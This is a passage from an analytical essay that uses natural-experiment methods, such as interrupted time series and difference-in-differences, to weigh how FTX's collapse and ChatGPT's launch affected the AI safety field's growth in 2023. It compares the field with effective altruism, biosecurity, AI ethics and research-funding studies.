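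*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which an outside event is enough if it divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. FTX's failure divided the field in this way, because some organisations had relied on FTX and others had never received money from it. But a growth rate for the whole field averages over that difference and loses the useful information.

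### The most that follows

We can still draw a weaker conclusion. Let X stand for everything that affected growth in 2023 apart from the baseline and the lost money, so that G = B + M + X. If growth did not fall below the baseline, then M + X is at least zero, so X is at least −M. If the loss of money hurt growth, then −M is positive, and other influences added at least as many points as the loss removed.

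This result is real but modest. It sets a floor for X only relative to M, which is unknown, so the two may have offset each other at only half a point each. X also covers much more than ChatGPT, including GPT-4, the field's own campaigns, the UK government's taskforce and Jaan Tallinn's larger gifts. Someone who thinks money drives everything could accept the bound and say that other people's money filled the gap.

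Both premises need outside support. The loss very likely hurt the field, but the evidence for this comes from particular cases, such as the unpaid grants, and not from the growth rate. It is less certain that growth stayed at or above the baseline. The field probably grew by an average of between 17% and 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. If growth in 2023 was in that range and the baseline was 28%, the rate that the 2022 headcount gave for technical researchers, then growth that year was somewhere between 11 percentage points below the baseline and 12 above it. If it was below, the argument would instead show that the loss of money outweighed everything else combined.

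### Which baseline?

The usual way to estimate a baseline for a single population is an interrupted time series. The researcher fits a trend to the figures from before an event, extends it past the event, and treats the gap between the extended trend and the actual figures as the effect. The standard equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

where Y is the outcome, T is time, and X (here only a marker for the event) is 0 before it and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the earlier trend. β₂ measures a sudden jump at the event and β₃ a lasting change in the slope.

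*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. The data covered 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with hundreds of cases each month. After the ban, admissions fell about 11% below the earlier trend. The estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, as *Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series Designs* (2020) points out.

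Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, describe at least 12 observations on each side of the event as good practice, though some researchers accept six. Yearly counts of new AI safety organisations give only one observation for 2023, and one observation after the event can't distinguish a temporary setback from a lasting slowdown.

The yearly counts also give contradictory baselines for 2023. In McAleese's list, the number of technical organisations grew by 23% in 2020, 56% in 2021, 56% in 2022 and 26% in 2023. Growth in 2023 was 30 percentage points below the pace of the previous two years but slightly above the 24% a year that McAleese fitted to the whole period. The percentages are rough, but no plausible correction would make the two baselines agree.

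The field's growth had already jumped in 2021, so something other than ChatGPT or FTX's bankruptcy was affecting it. Stockton and colleagues describe a check in which the researcher pretends that the event happened earlier than it did and sees whether the method finds an effect where there should be none. Here, pretending that the event happened at the start of 2021 would produce a larger apparent effect than any in the 2023 counts.

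Part of the growth in 2022 came from FTX itself. Its Future Fund paid for new projects and led other donors to spend more freely. Open Philanthropy later wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made resources seem more abundant and "lowered our own bar". For example, it would not have made its grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, under the higher bar it adopted after the collapse. FTX can't explain the growth in 2021, because the Future Fund opened only in February 2022, but 2021 was also a good year for donors' wealth. At the end of that year Open Philanthropy's assets were about twice what they were a year later.

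Evaluations of job training face the reverse of this problem, known as Ashenfelter's dip. People often enrol in training because they have just lost a job, so their earnings fall shortly before the course begins. A trend line through the falling earnings predicts a further fall, so when earnings recover, the method wrongly credits the course. Baicker and Svoronos warn that an interrupted time series produces a larger error than a simple before-and-after comparison, because it extends the misleading trend. AI safety had a bulge before the event instead of a dip, so extending the trend makes 2023 look worse than it was.

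The baseline also depends on what a year without the money shock would have looked like. If FTX had survived and kept paying, the field would have continued at its 2022 pace. If FTX had never existed, the field would have been less active in 2022 too. The first scenario is the right comparison for finding out what happens when a big donor disappears, and the second for finding out whether the field was better off for having had that donor. In the second, M includes the lasting benefits of grants already spent as well as the harm from clawbacks. With the organisation counts, the choice could move the baseline by about 30 points.

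Even plenty of data would not guarantee a good baseline. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and drew 30,000 names from a waiting list of 90,000. Because the winners were chosen at random, comparing them with the losers showed reliably that insurance increased visits to emergency departments. Baicker and Svoronos then ignored the losers and compared the winners' visits with a projection of the winners' earlier trend. This method showed a large fall in visits, and the usual corrections did not remove it.

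The method does better in some settings. Baicker and Svoronos report that Fretheim and colleagues reanalysed trials of nine changes inside health facilities, such as computerised alerts for doctors, and matched the randomised results in all but one. But outside events are easier to spot and allow for in a clinic than in a whole population. The growth of the AI safety field in 2023 could have been affected by almost anything that happened in technology, politics and the markets.

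### Late losses and late gains

An interrupted time series works best when the outcome responds quickly or after a known delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues chose coronary events for this reason. Smoke affects the heart quickly, whereas lung cancer may appear many years later, so lung cancer deaths would have been of little use in judging a smoking ban introduced the year before. They advise researchers to decide in advance when an effect should appear, because picking the delay that best fits the data makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

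The size of the AI safety field is more like lung cancer, in that it responds slowly to its causes. Someone who received a one-year grant from the Future Fund in the summer of 2022 could work until the summer of 2023 before running out of money. Organisations with multi-year grants from other donors could last longer, and clawback suits remained possible until November 2024. The gains also came slowly. Open Philanthropy advertised its new grantmaking jobs in late September 2023, and applications to MATS rose steeply only in 2024.

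Suppose the lost money reduced growth by 3 points in 2023 and 9 in 2024, while ChatGPT added 5 points each year. Growth in 2023 would be 2 points above the baseline, and most people would conclude that the loss had done little harm. Total growth over the two years would be 2 points below the baseline. If instead the lost money took effect quickly and new recruits came slowly, 2023 would look bad and the total might be good. The MATS applications suggest that recruits did come slowly, but nobody has comparable figures for when the grantees who lost their funding gave up.

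Measuring over two or three years would catch more late effects, but it would also pick up the effects of more unrelated causes, such as stronger AI models and hiring by government institutes in 2024.

### Too many shocks

Linden (2026), in *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis*, notes that a single series gives a sound estimate only if no other event affects the outcome at the same time. GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit all came in 2023, after the ChatGPT launch. Calling the combined effect of the launch and these events "ChatGPT" or "progress in AI" is a choice of label.

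Funding also changed in several ways, including larger gifts from Tallinn and smaller ones from Open Philanthropy. These changes belong in X if M means only the loss of FTX's grants, and in M if it means the change in all philanthropic money. In the second case, the size of the shock depends on how one spreads the multi-year grants over time.

FTX's failure also caused a scandal. The field drew many of its recruits from effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had been the movement's best-known donor. After the fraud came to light, many effective altruism organisations paused or reduced their outreach. Open Philanthropy's chief executive wrote that Wytham Abbey, which critics mocked as an "effective altruist castle", had damaged the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it. Such damage could discourage students from joining the field even if they had never applied for a grant. If the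 collapse reduced the field's growth by 10 points and the scandal accounted for 6 of them, losing a donor without a scandal would have reduced it by only 4. Attributing the whole drop to lost funding would therefore overstate how much the field depends on money.

ChatGPT may have changed how the field was measured as well as the field itself. Baicker and Svoronos give the example of a hospital that adopts electronic records just as a new treatment begins. If the new system makes a condition easier to record, the number of cases will seem to change even if patients' health doesn't. Similarly, researchers who only relabelled their existing work as AI governance after ChatGPT would end up in C.

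### Did AI make the donors richer?

According to *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (2020), the event in a natural experiment is as good as random only if it is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. Donors' wealth could break this condition. If enthusiasm for AI raised the price of donors' shares and they gave more as a result, part of ChatGPT's effect on the field would have come through their donations.

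Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Meta, the company that owns Facebook, had caused much of the swing in Open Philanthropy's assets. The shares lost about 64% of their value in 2022 and nearly tripled in 2023, which seems at first to fit the idea that the AI boom rescued the field's main donor.

The timing of Meta's rebound doesn't fit ChatGPT's launch so well. Meta's shares reached their lowest point in early November 2022, more than three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and had risen by about a third by the end of the year. On 9 November the company announced 11,000 job cuts, and in February its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised investors a "year of efficiency". Its advertising business was recovering at the same time. Investors became keener on large technology companies during 2023, partly because of AI, and Meta credited AI with improving its advertising and recommendations. AI probably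 explains some of the rebound, but nobody can say precisely how much.

Open Philanthropy's assets rose from 50% to 75% of their level at the end of 2021. If AI caused a third of that rise, it left Open Philanthropy about an eighth richer than it would otherwise have been. The budget rule that Holden Karnofsky set out in early 2023 made yearly spending roughly proportional to capital, so in time the budget might also end up an eighth larger. But Open Philanthropy's AI grants fell in 2023, and it said it was short of staff, not money. This link between the two shocks therefore had little effect on growth in 2023, though it may matter for later years.

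Moskovitz and Tallinn also owned shares in Anthropic, whose value depended directly on how investors saw AI. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so in 2023 this wealth was mostly on paper. Still, the more a field's donors invest in AI companies, the less sense it makes to treat "money" and "progress in AI" as rival explanations. When a donor can afford a grant only because an AI company did well, both explanations apply.

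The market fall of 2022 also connects the shocks, because it hit cryptocurrencies and technology shares together and so contributed both to FTX's troubles and to Open Philanthropy's losses. The field's two largest donors were therefore never independent, and a bad year for one was likely to be bad for the other.

### When the effects don't add up

The worked numbers so far rest on the assumption that the interaction was zero, which is unlikely. Someone inspired by ChatGPT to work on AI safety still needs a salary. With FTX's money gone, fewer newcomers could get one, so ChatGPT would have enlarged the field less than if it had launched a year earlier. On the other hand, ChatGPT may have reduced the damage from the lost money, because governments and companies that had become interested in AI could hire people whose grants had ended.

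Suppose that baseline growth is 25%, that the loss of FTX's money alone would have reduced it to 15%, and that ChatGPT alone would have raised it to 40%. The separate effects are −10 and +15 percentage points, which would give 30% growth if they added up. If actual growth was 26%, the interaction is −4 points. The effect of ChatGPT is then 15 points if the field still has FTX's money and 11 points if it doesn't, and both figures are equally correct.

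Even the sign of the interaction depends on how one measures effects. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, explains that researchers can compare risks by subtracting or by dividing. In the example, the money shock alone multiplies growth by 0.6 and ChatGPT alone multiplies it by 1.6, so together they should multiply it by 0.96, which gives 24%. Actual growth was 26%, so on this scale the two shocks seem to have reinforced each other. The guide adds that neither scale points to a particular mechanism, so the arithmetic can't show whether newcomers were short of jobs or stranded grantees found new ones.

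The best direct evidence is from MATS, which had about seven applicants for each place in the summer of 2023 and described itself as short of money. That suggests the interaction was negative for people entering the field, because attention brought more candidates than the programme could pay for. For experienced researchers with several possible employers, the interaction could well have been positive.

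### What "relative weight" means

Even without all these problems, someone who knew exactly how the field responded to money and to AI might not be able to say which mattered more.

It sometimes makes sense to ask which of two causes contributed more. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law gives the strength of one force and Coulomb's law the strength of the other. The forces have the same units and add together, so a physicist can calculate which contributes more. In the case of AI safety, money and AI progress have no common unit. Money is measured in dollars, but a unit of AI progress could be a new model, a gain on a benchmark or a doubling of news coverage.

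If we compare the two causes in percentage points of growth, which one mattered more depends on the size of the change assumed for each, even when the effect of each dollar stays the same. Suppose that the field loses one point of growth for every $10 million of grants it loses, and that ChatGPT added five points. If the field lost the $32 million that the Future Fund had awarded for AI safety, the loss lowered growth by 3.2 points and ChatGPT mattered more. If it lost the $77 million that the fund would have given in a full year at the same pace, the loss lowered growth by 7.7 points and mattered more than ChatGPT.

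"AI progress matters more than money" is therefore incomplete without the amounts of progress and money being compared. The arrival of a system that can replace most researchers matters more than a small grant, but a minor software update matters less than the loss of every donor. Neither comparison helps a grantmaker much, who needs to know how much growth the next $10 million would buy. That figure may fall as spending rises, because the best projects usually get money first.

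People sometimes also use relative weight to mean how much of the year-to-year variation in growth each cause explains, which can be misleading too. If donors gave exactly the same amount every year, changes in funding would explain none of the variation and progress in AI might explain nearly all of it, even though the field would collapse if the donors stopped giving.

Statisticians have methods for dividing responsibility for an outcome among its causes after the event. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for two factors that are each either present or absent. Treating a cause as present or absent fixes the size of the change in advance. People discussing money and AI usually leave that size unspecified. But working out what each factor contributed also requires some idea of what would have happened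 with only one of them and with neither, and the growth of the whole field in 2023 is a single case in which both were present.

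## What happened where only one shock struck?

Both shocks hit AI safety in November 2022, but each also reached groups that the other largely missed. The wider effective altruism movement and biosecurity (work to prevent dangerous pandemics) lost FTX money and got no comparable boost from ChatGPT. AI ethics, which deals with harms such as biased algorithms, and mainstream machine learning got the boost but had never relied on FTX. Comparing these groups before and after that month gives a rough idea of how AI safety might have fared with only one of the shocks.

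### Comparing changes

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. In a well-known example, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. Pennsylvania's minimum wage stayed at $4.25. Average employment per restaurant rose from 20.44 to 21.03 full-time-equivalent workers in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. New Jersey gained 0.59 and Pennsylvania lost 2.16, so the estimated effect of the higher wage was about 2.75 extra full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant.

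In general,

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the group that the event affected, B is the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mark the times before and after. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the groups, such as Pennsylvania's larger restaurants, and anything that affected both equally, such as a recession. It doesn't remove a difference in where the groups were already heading. The method therefore assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers usually check whether the groups had moved together beforehand, which makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it.

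The table sorts the groups by which of the two shocks struck them. The dollar figures are what the Future Fund had awarded in each area by June 2022 (Beckstead et al., 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*).

| | Lost FTX money | Lost little or no FTX money |
|---|---|---|
| **Boost from ChatGPT** | AI safety ($20 million) | AI ethics, mainstream machine learning |
| **No comparable boost** | Effective altruism at large ($34 million), biosecurity ($30 million) | Global health charities |

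Suppose AI safety grew 26% in 2023, biosecurity 15%, AI ethics 40% and global health 25%, and that all four would have grown equally fast without the shocks. Then AI safety's 11-point lead over biosecurity is the effect of ChatGPT on a field that had just lost money, and its 14-point lag behind AI ethics is the effect of losing money during an AI boom. The four figures together also give the interaction between the shocks, which is 26 − 15 − 40 + 25 = −4 points. The real figures are much patchier than these, and global health is a poor fourth group because it shares donors, and some of the scandal, with effective altruism.

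### Effective altruism after the collapse

Effective altruism has the best data of the comparison groups, and many of its figures changed direction when FTX failed. Its main newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month from June 2020 to early November 2022, then lost about 150 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which publishes the figures, corrected an error in the data and then described the subscriber total as at a standstill from mid-2023.

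In 2023, new pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate at least 10% of their income, ran about 70% below the previous year's rate. A full-year projection showed a smaller fall of 44%, from 1,493 pledges to 831. Part of the drop came from the organisation's decision to skip its usual year-end pledge drive, though that can hardly explain low numbers in the spring. In its own evaluation, Giving What We Can estimated that pledge growth in 2023 and 2024 was about 40% lower than in 2020 to 2022. It attributed this to slower growth in effective altruism generally and to its own failure to focus on pledges until early 2024.

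The number of small donors also fell. EA Funds, the platform that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, had about 10% fewer monthly donors at the start of 2023 than a year before, and about 20% fewer by September. The drop began within weeks of the bankruptcy. In the previous five years, EA Funds had on average 36% more donors in December than in November, because many people give at the end of the year, but in December 2022 the increase was 6%.

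The exception was 80,000 Hours. Its newsletter was on course to grow from 279,000 subscribers to 487,000 in 2023, and clicks on its job board nearly doubled. Several of its other measures dipped in the first half of the year, and the number of career advice calls barely changed. Its outreach team of three was unusually large, so it may simply have recruited harder than the rest of the movement. It had also long recommended careers in AI safety, and some of its new readers may have come because of ChatGPT. In that case, ChatGPT also boosted effective altruism, and comparing the two understates what AI safety gained.

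A broader compilation covered 14 projects in and around the movement, including 80,000 Hours and a popular blog. It projected that first contact with these projects, such as website visits and newsletter subscriptions, would grow by 30% in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022. Because the compilation compared yearly totals, it could show a slowdown even if first contact had begun to fall. For example, if a measure climbs all through 2022 and falls by the same amount through 2023, the two totals are equal. Monthly figures would show the turning point, so they are better for dating a shock.

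CEA reported moderate declines in engagement with its programmes in 2023 and 2024, followed by growth of 20% to 25% in 2025. The 2024 decline was partly CEA's own choice, because it "explicitly deprioritized trying to grow the EA community" that year, according to *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026.

### Scandal without lost grants

Subscribing to a free newsletter or making a small donation doesn't require a grant, so the loss of FTX's grants can explain the falls only indirectly, through smaller budgets for outreach. Disgust at the fraud, or embarrassment about being associated with it, is a more direct explanation.

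Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 effective altruists in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, their average satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower than they recalled it being at the start of November. Among the 951 people who gave both scores, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% more satisfied. About 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. Only 25% said the FTX collapse had given them concerns about the principles of effective altruism.

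Recalled feelings are unreliable, and people who had already left in anger probably didn't fill in the survey. But in the main annual survey, where people rated only their current satisfaction, those who responded after the collapse also gave lower scores than those who responded before it, whatever their level of involvement. Average satisfaction then fell from 6.99 just after the collapse to 6.77 a year later (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*). Other controversies had broken out in the meantime, so FTX wasn't the only possible reason.

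People outside effective altruism seem to have noticed the FTX collapse much less than those inside it. Between November 2022 and February 2023, only 13 of 233 university students who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked them about the movement. The damage seems to have come mainly through people who already belonged to the movement or were close to joining.

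The FTX scandal probably hurt AI safety less than it hurt effective altruism. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' survey who gave more weight to long-term causes, including AI risk, were less concerned about the affair and less likely to want to distance themselves. A machine learning student could also take up AI safety after using ChatGPT without ever dealing with effective altruism. If the scandal reduced growth by, say, 20 points in effective altruism and 5 points in AI safety, a simple difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute 15 points of the gap between them to ChatGPT.

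### Biosecurity

Biosecurity avoids some of this problem, since many of its recipients were companies and university groups with little connection to effective altruism. It also lost a lot of money. Service (2022), in *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists*, listed awards of $10 million to HelixNano for vaccine research and $2 million to Sherlock Biosciences for tests that detect infections. 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, had received $375,000 from FTX's charities. When the article appeared, it was unclear how much of the awarded money the Future Fund had paid out.

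The Future Fund's 30 biosecurity awards averaged about $1 million, while its 76 AI awards averaged about $260,000. Regrantors had chosen only 11 of the biosecurity awards, worth about $1 million in all, so losing the regrantors did far less harm in biosecurity than in AI safety.

After the collapse, biosecurity and AI safety were treated more alike. Open Philanthropy's emergency call of November 2022, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, covered biosecurity, AI risk and longtermist community building, and Open Philanthropy promised to judge applications by each programme's usual standard. The higher funding bar of 2023 also applied across these areas. Biosecurity is therefore a better comparison for AI safety than AI ethics is, because the same main donor, with the same reduced wealth, had to decide how much of the funding gap to fill in each field.

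Open Philanthropy kept funding biosecurity, but there is no sign of a surge. Its grants list, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes $50,000 in 2023 and $900,000 in 2024 for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) found that Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk grants included more money for AI than in the previous five years, and about the same for other areas. A reader doubted that the other areas were holding up, because three well-known groups working on catastrophic risks more broadly had shrunk: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. He didn't say when or why they shrank.

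Biosecurity also faced a separate shock in these years as Covid receded. The US government ended its public health emergency in May 2023, and officials and donors had less reason to think about pandemics than in 2021. Governments spend far more on biosecurity than philanthropists do. One estimate puts global spending at about $130 billion, with biosecurity loosely defined to include most work on preventing or limiting outbreaks. If biosecurity was already losing attention, its weak growth after 2022 overstates the harm from FTX, and comparing it with AI safety overstates the effect of ChatGPT.

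### AI ethics and machine learning

The groups that experienced only the attention shock should show how fast AI safety might have grown if it had not lost funding. For mainstream machine learning, the clearest before-and-after comparison comes from ICLR, a leading conference. It received about 3,400 papers for its 2022 conference, 5,000 for 2023 and 7,300 for 2024. The 2023 deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release, and the 2024 deadline fell ten months after it. Submissions grew by about 46% in both years.

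Researchers were already moving into machine learning in large numbers, and ChatGPT's release didn't visibly speed this up in its first ten months. The release may still have changed what they worked on, since safety papers grew faster than other papers in 2023. Taken literally, the comparison implies that losing FTX's money did AI safety no harm. But it provides little evidence about small nonprofits or students with unpaid grants, because most of the new safety papers came from outside the field's own organisations.

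AI ethics gained donors. In November 2023 the White House announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. That was more than six times what the Future Fund had awarded for AI safety. However, the foundations might have given some of the money anyway, and it could also fund much besides ethics research.

At the same time, AI ethics lost jobs for reasons unrelated to FTX or ChatGPT. Elon Musk dismissed most of Twitter's machine learning ethics team in early November 2022, shortly after buying the company. Microsoft, which was cutting 10,000 jobs, closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, after the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. AI ethics therefore did not experience the boost alone, and it is hard to say whether it grew faster or slower than it would have without the layoffs.

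### Different starting speeds

Parallel trends are hard to believe for groups this different. The next table gives growth before and after for the measures that cover both years. The 2023 changes, except for the conference figures, are projections from data collected in August.

| Group | Measure | Change in 2022 | Change in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Views of Wikipedia's pages on AI safety and AI existential risk | −9% | +213% |
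| AI safety | Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund | +111% | +27% |
| AI safety | Safety papers at three machine learning conferences | +55% | +110% |
| Effective altruism | Views of Wikipedia's page on effective altruism | +231% | −27% |
| Effective altruism | Applications to EA Funds' other funds | +56% | −5% |
| Effective altruism | New Giving What We Can pledges | +22% | −44% |
| Effective altruism | 80,000 Hours newsletter subscribers | +62% | +74% |
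| Machine learning | Papers submitted to ICLR each autumn | +46% | +46% |

The application figures are the fairest test, because one organisation ran all the funds and counted applications the same way. In 2023 applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives most of its money to AI safety, grew by 27%, while applications to the other funds fell by 5%. That gap of 32 points was down from 55 points in 2022. If the gap would otherwise have stayed at 55 points, the events after November 2022 reduced AI safety's growth in applications relative to the other causes by 23 points.

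The result is different again on a proportional scale. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund grew by a factor of 2.11 in 2022 and 1.27 in 2023, a 40% fall in the growth factor. The factor for the other funds fell from 1.56 to 0.95, or 39%. By this measure, the two groups slowed almost equally, and the shocks made no difference between them. The same four numbers can therefore be read as a large gain, a loss or no effect, depending on which trend would have continued without the shocks. Applications also rise when people lose other funding, so they reflect need as well as growth.

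Some measures of support for effective altruism were already falling before FTX failed. Donations through EA Funds in the first nine months of 2022 were about 44% lower than in the same months of 2021, an exceptionally good year for donors. Visits to the movement's introductory web page declined from February 2022 until that summer, when publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* interrupted the fall. The book and the FTX scandal both helped to raise Wikipedia views in 2022, so some drop in 2023 was almost certain.

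### People and donors who moved to AI

A comparison group is useful only if the event doesn't affect it. ChatGPT may have drawn people and money from other causes into AI safety, in which case the comparison counts each move twice. Suppose biosecurity and AI safety each have 100 people and would otherwise stay the same size, and ChatGPT persuades five people to move from biosecurity to AI safety. AI safety grows by 5% and biosecurity shrinks by 5%, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 10 percentage points, even though AI safety gained only five people and the two fields together didn't grow.

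There are signs of such a move within effective altruism. Logged-in users of the LessWrong forum were on course to rise by 51% in 2023, after rising by 33% in 2022, and the number of well-received posts about AI there doubled. The Effective Altruism Forum's monthly users more than doubled in the year to October 2022, but there were no more in August 2023 than a year earlier. Some people presumably spent their time on LessWrong instead.

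The evidence on donors is more mixed. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted 89 organisations by their websites and found that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in 2025 went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. But a single year's split can't show a change, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, had favoured AI long before ChatGPT. In Jacco's data, funding between 2022 and 2024 fell by 9% in global health, 23% in animal welfare, 21% in building the movement and 13% in the category that combines AI with other long-term risks. Jacco thought that the extra money for AI was either new or had come from causes unconnected with long-term risk, which would mean that it wasn't taken from biosecurity. Jacco first concluded that funding across effective altruism had been shrinking since 2022, but withdrew the claim after adding missing donors to the data.

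### The direction of the effects

Most of these problems make ChatGPT's benefit to AI safety look larger than it was. The scandal, the end of the Covid emergency and the movement of people into AI all held back the comparison groups more than AI safety. The gap between AI safety and the causes that lost FTX money is therefore better treated as an upper bound on the benefit than as an estimate of it. The main exception is 80,000 Hours, whose growth may be partly due to interest in AI.

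The evidence still supports a positive effect of ChatGPT's launch on interest in AI risk. Views of the Wikipedia pages more than tripled after falling slightly the year before, and neither a scandal in a neighbouring movement nor a few people changing causes could explain that increase. A positive effect on people, organisations and grants is likely but much less certain, because the estimated effect on applications is positive or negative depending on the trend assumed. Both estimates also include the effects of GPT-4 and the other events of 2023.

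Losing FTX's money probably hurt AI safety, though this comparison can't show how much. Causes that lost the money and had no AI boom to help them mostly stalled or shrank, and it is hard to see why the same loss would have been harmless in AI safety. Scandal explains some of that decline, but it doesn't easily explain why a vaccine company or a pandemic charity whose grant never arrived got into trouble. These groups therefore don't support the claim that money matters little. AI safety kept growing in 2023, but it had the AI boom to help it.

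## What do other funding shocks show?

Effective altruism and biosecurity lost FTX's money, but a scandal and the end of the Covid emergency affected them too. The effect of money alone is easier to measure in large government-funded sciences, where grants sometimes lapse or shrink for reasons unrelated to the research. Thousands of other scientists keep their normal funding and can serve as a comparison.

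### When a grant lapses

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of the country's medical research. Its standard grant, the R01, runs for several years, and then the head of the laboratory applies to renew it. If the renewal comes late, the laboratory has to pay its staff from other money or let them go.

Economists at Harvard Business School, the US Census Bureau and a consulting firm used these delays to measure how a break in funding affects staff. They linked university payrolls to tax records to follow people who left, and compared staff whose laboratory's renewal was more than 30 days late with staff whose funding continued. In laboratories with only one R01, a gap raised the chance of having no job in the US by 3 percentage points, an increase of 40%. About half of the people pushed out of work seem to have left the country for good, and they were 90% less likely to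 publish in a given year. Among staff who kept working in the US, those with a gap earned 20% less than those without one. Graduate students and postdocs were among the worst affected.

A funding gap of a few weeks can therefore push people out of research permanently, although most of the staff in these laboratories kept working. An independent AI safety researcher with an unpaid FTX grant was more exposed than a laboratory technician, because a professor can often find a few months' pay for a technician elsewhere. One technician took a job with six months of guaranteed money and then worked full-time for four years on pay pieced together from half a dozen grants. FTX's grantees never received the money, so 3 points is probably too low a figure for them. But many of them could program and find well-paid work, sometimes on a company's safety team, so some who lost grants may have left charity-funded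 research but stayed in the field.

### Cuts to one line of research

Babina, He and colleagues studied larger losses in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*. Each US federal research programme covers a narrow subject, such as cardiovascular disease, and its budget sometimes drops sharply for a while. They looked at temporary drops of at least 40% and followed about 18,000 people at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017. They compared researchers whose subject had lost money with researchers whose subject never had. Outcomes in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the cuts.

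After a funding cut, researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more often cited. Their chance of founding a high-technology company fell by about 80%, and the effect was strongest among graduate students and postdocs. Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents were weaker and more often belonged to private companies.

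Other funders replaced part of the money. Private funding rose by 29% in subjects that had any, and researchers' total funding fell by only 14%. Babina and colleagues argue that the change of funder mattered as well as the loss of money, because companies attach conditions to their grants that federal agencies do not. The effects came from researchers who needed new money soon, and those who had recently won a grant were hardly affected.

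In AI safety, too, established groups with multi-year grants mostly held steady in 2023, while people who needed money that year struggled. Companies and governments also supplied much of the new money, and companies may prefer to fund safety research that improves their products.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI safety. In the universities, a 14% drop in funding went with a 15% drop in papers, roughly one for one. Charitable grants for AI safety fell by between a fifth and a third from 2022 to 2023, depending on how much FTX money recipients kept. At the same ratio, groups that depended on those grants would have done between a fifth and a third less work than otherwise. Multi-year grants would soften the effect, but having few donors would worsen it. A heart researcher can apply to a related federal programme, whereas an AI safety researcher turned down by the remaining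 donors might have had nowhere else to apply.

### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

A different question is whether extra money attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a subject it thinks scientists have neglected and invites applications. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to measure how scientists respond to money. He scored how closely each call resembled a scientist's earlier papers by the subjects they shared, giving rare subjects more weight. Then he estimated how the resemblance, the money on offer and the expected competition affected whether scientists applied.

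How closely a new project resembled scientists' previous work mattered far more than money. According to an early version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a "qualitatively small" change of direction required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers's appendix gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project, while work on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be a more typical change. Expected funding would have to be about four times as high to make up for a difference of that size.

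The estimate may understate how much money can sway what scientists study. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls for proposals to fill gaps, which suggests that scientists were less interested in those subjects to begin with. The scientists who applied were unusually productive, so their work may be worth more than the extra cost.

These figures suggest that donors may struggle to turn established professors into AI safety researchers. They apply less to students, who have not yet specialised. Many MATS scholars, for example, would have accepted a smaller stipend. Changing subject is also more expensive for a virologist than for a programmer, since a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000.

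The similarity between researchers' old and new topics may also explain why safety papers multiplied in 2023 and 2024 without much money from the field's donors. Once chatbots became a normal subject for machine learning researchers, someone who already studied how to fool image-recognition software could study how to fool a chatbot instead. ChatGPT would then have brought researchers in by making safety work more similar to what they already did. Nobody has measured this similarity for AI safety, so this is only a plausible explanation.

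### After the Madoff fraud

The nearest parallel to the FTX collapse is the fraud of Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager. On 11 December 2008 he reportedly admitted that his business was a giant Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. Within days at least five foundations announced they were closing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Scandal's Wake* (2009).

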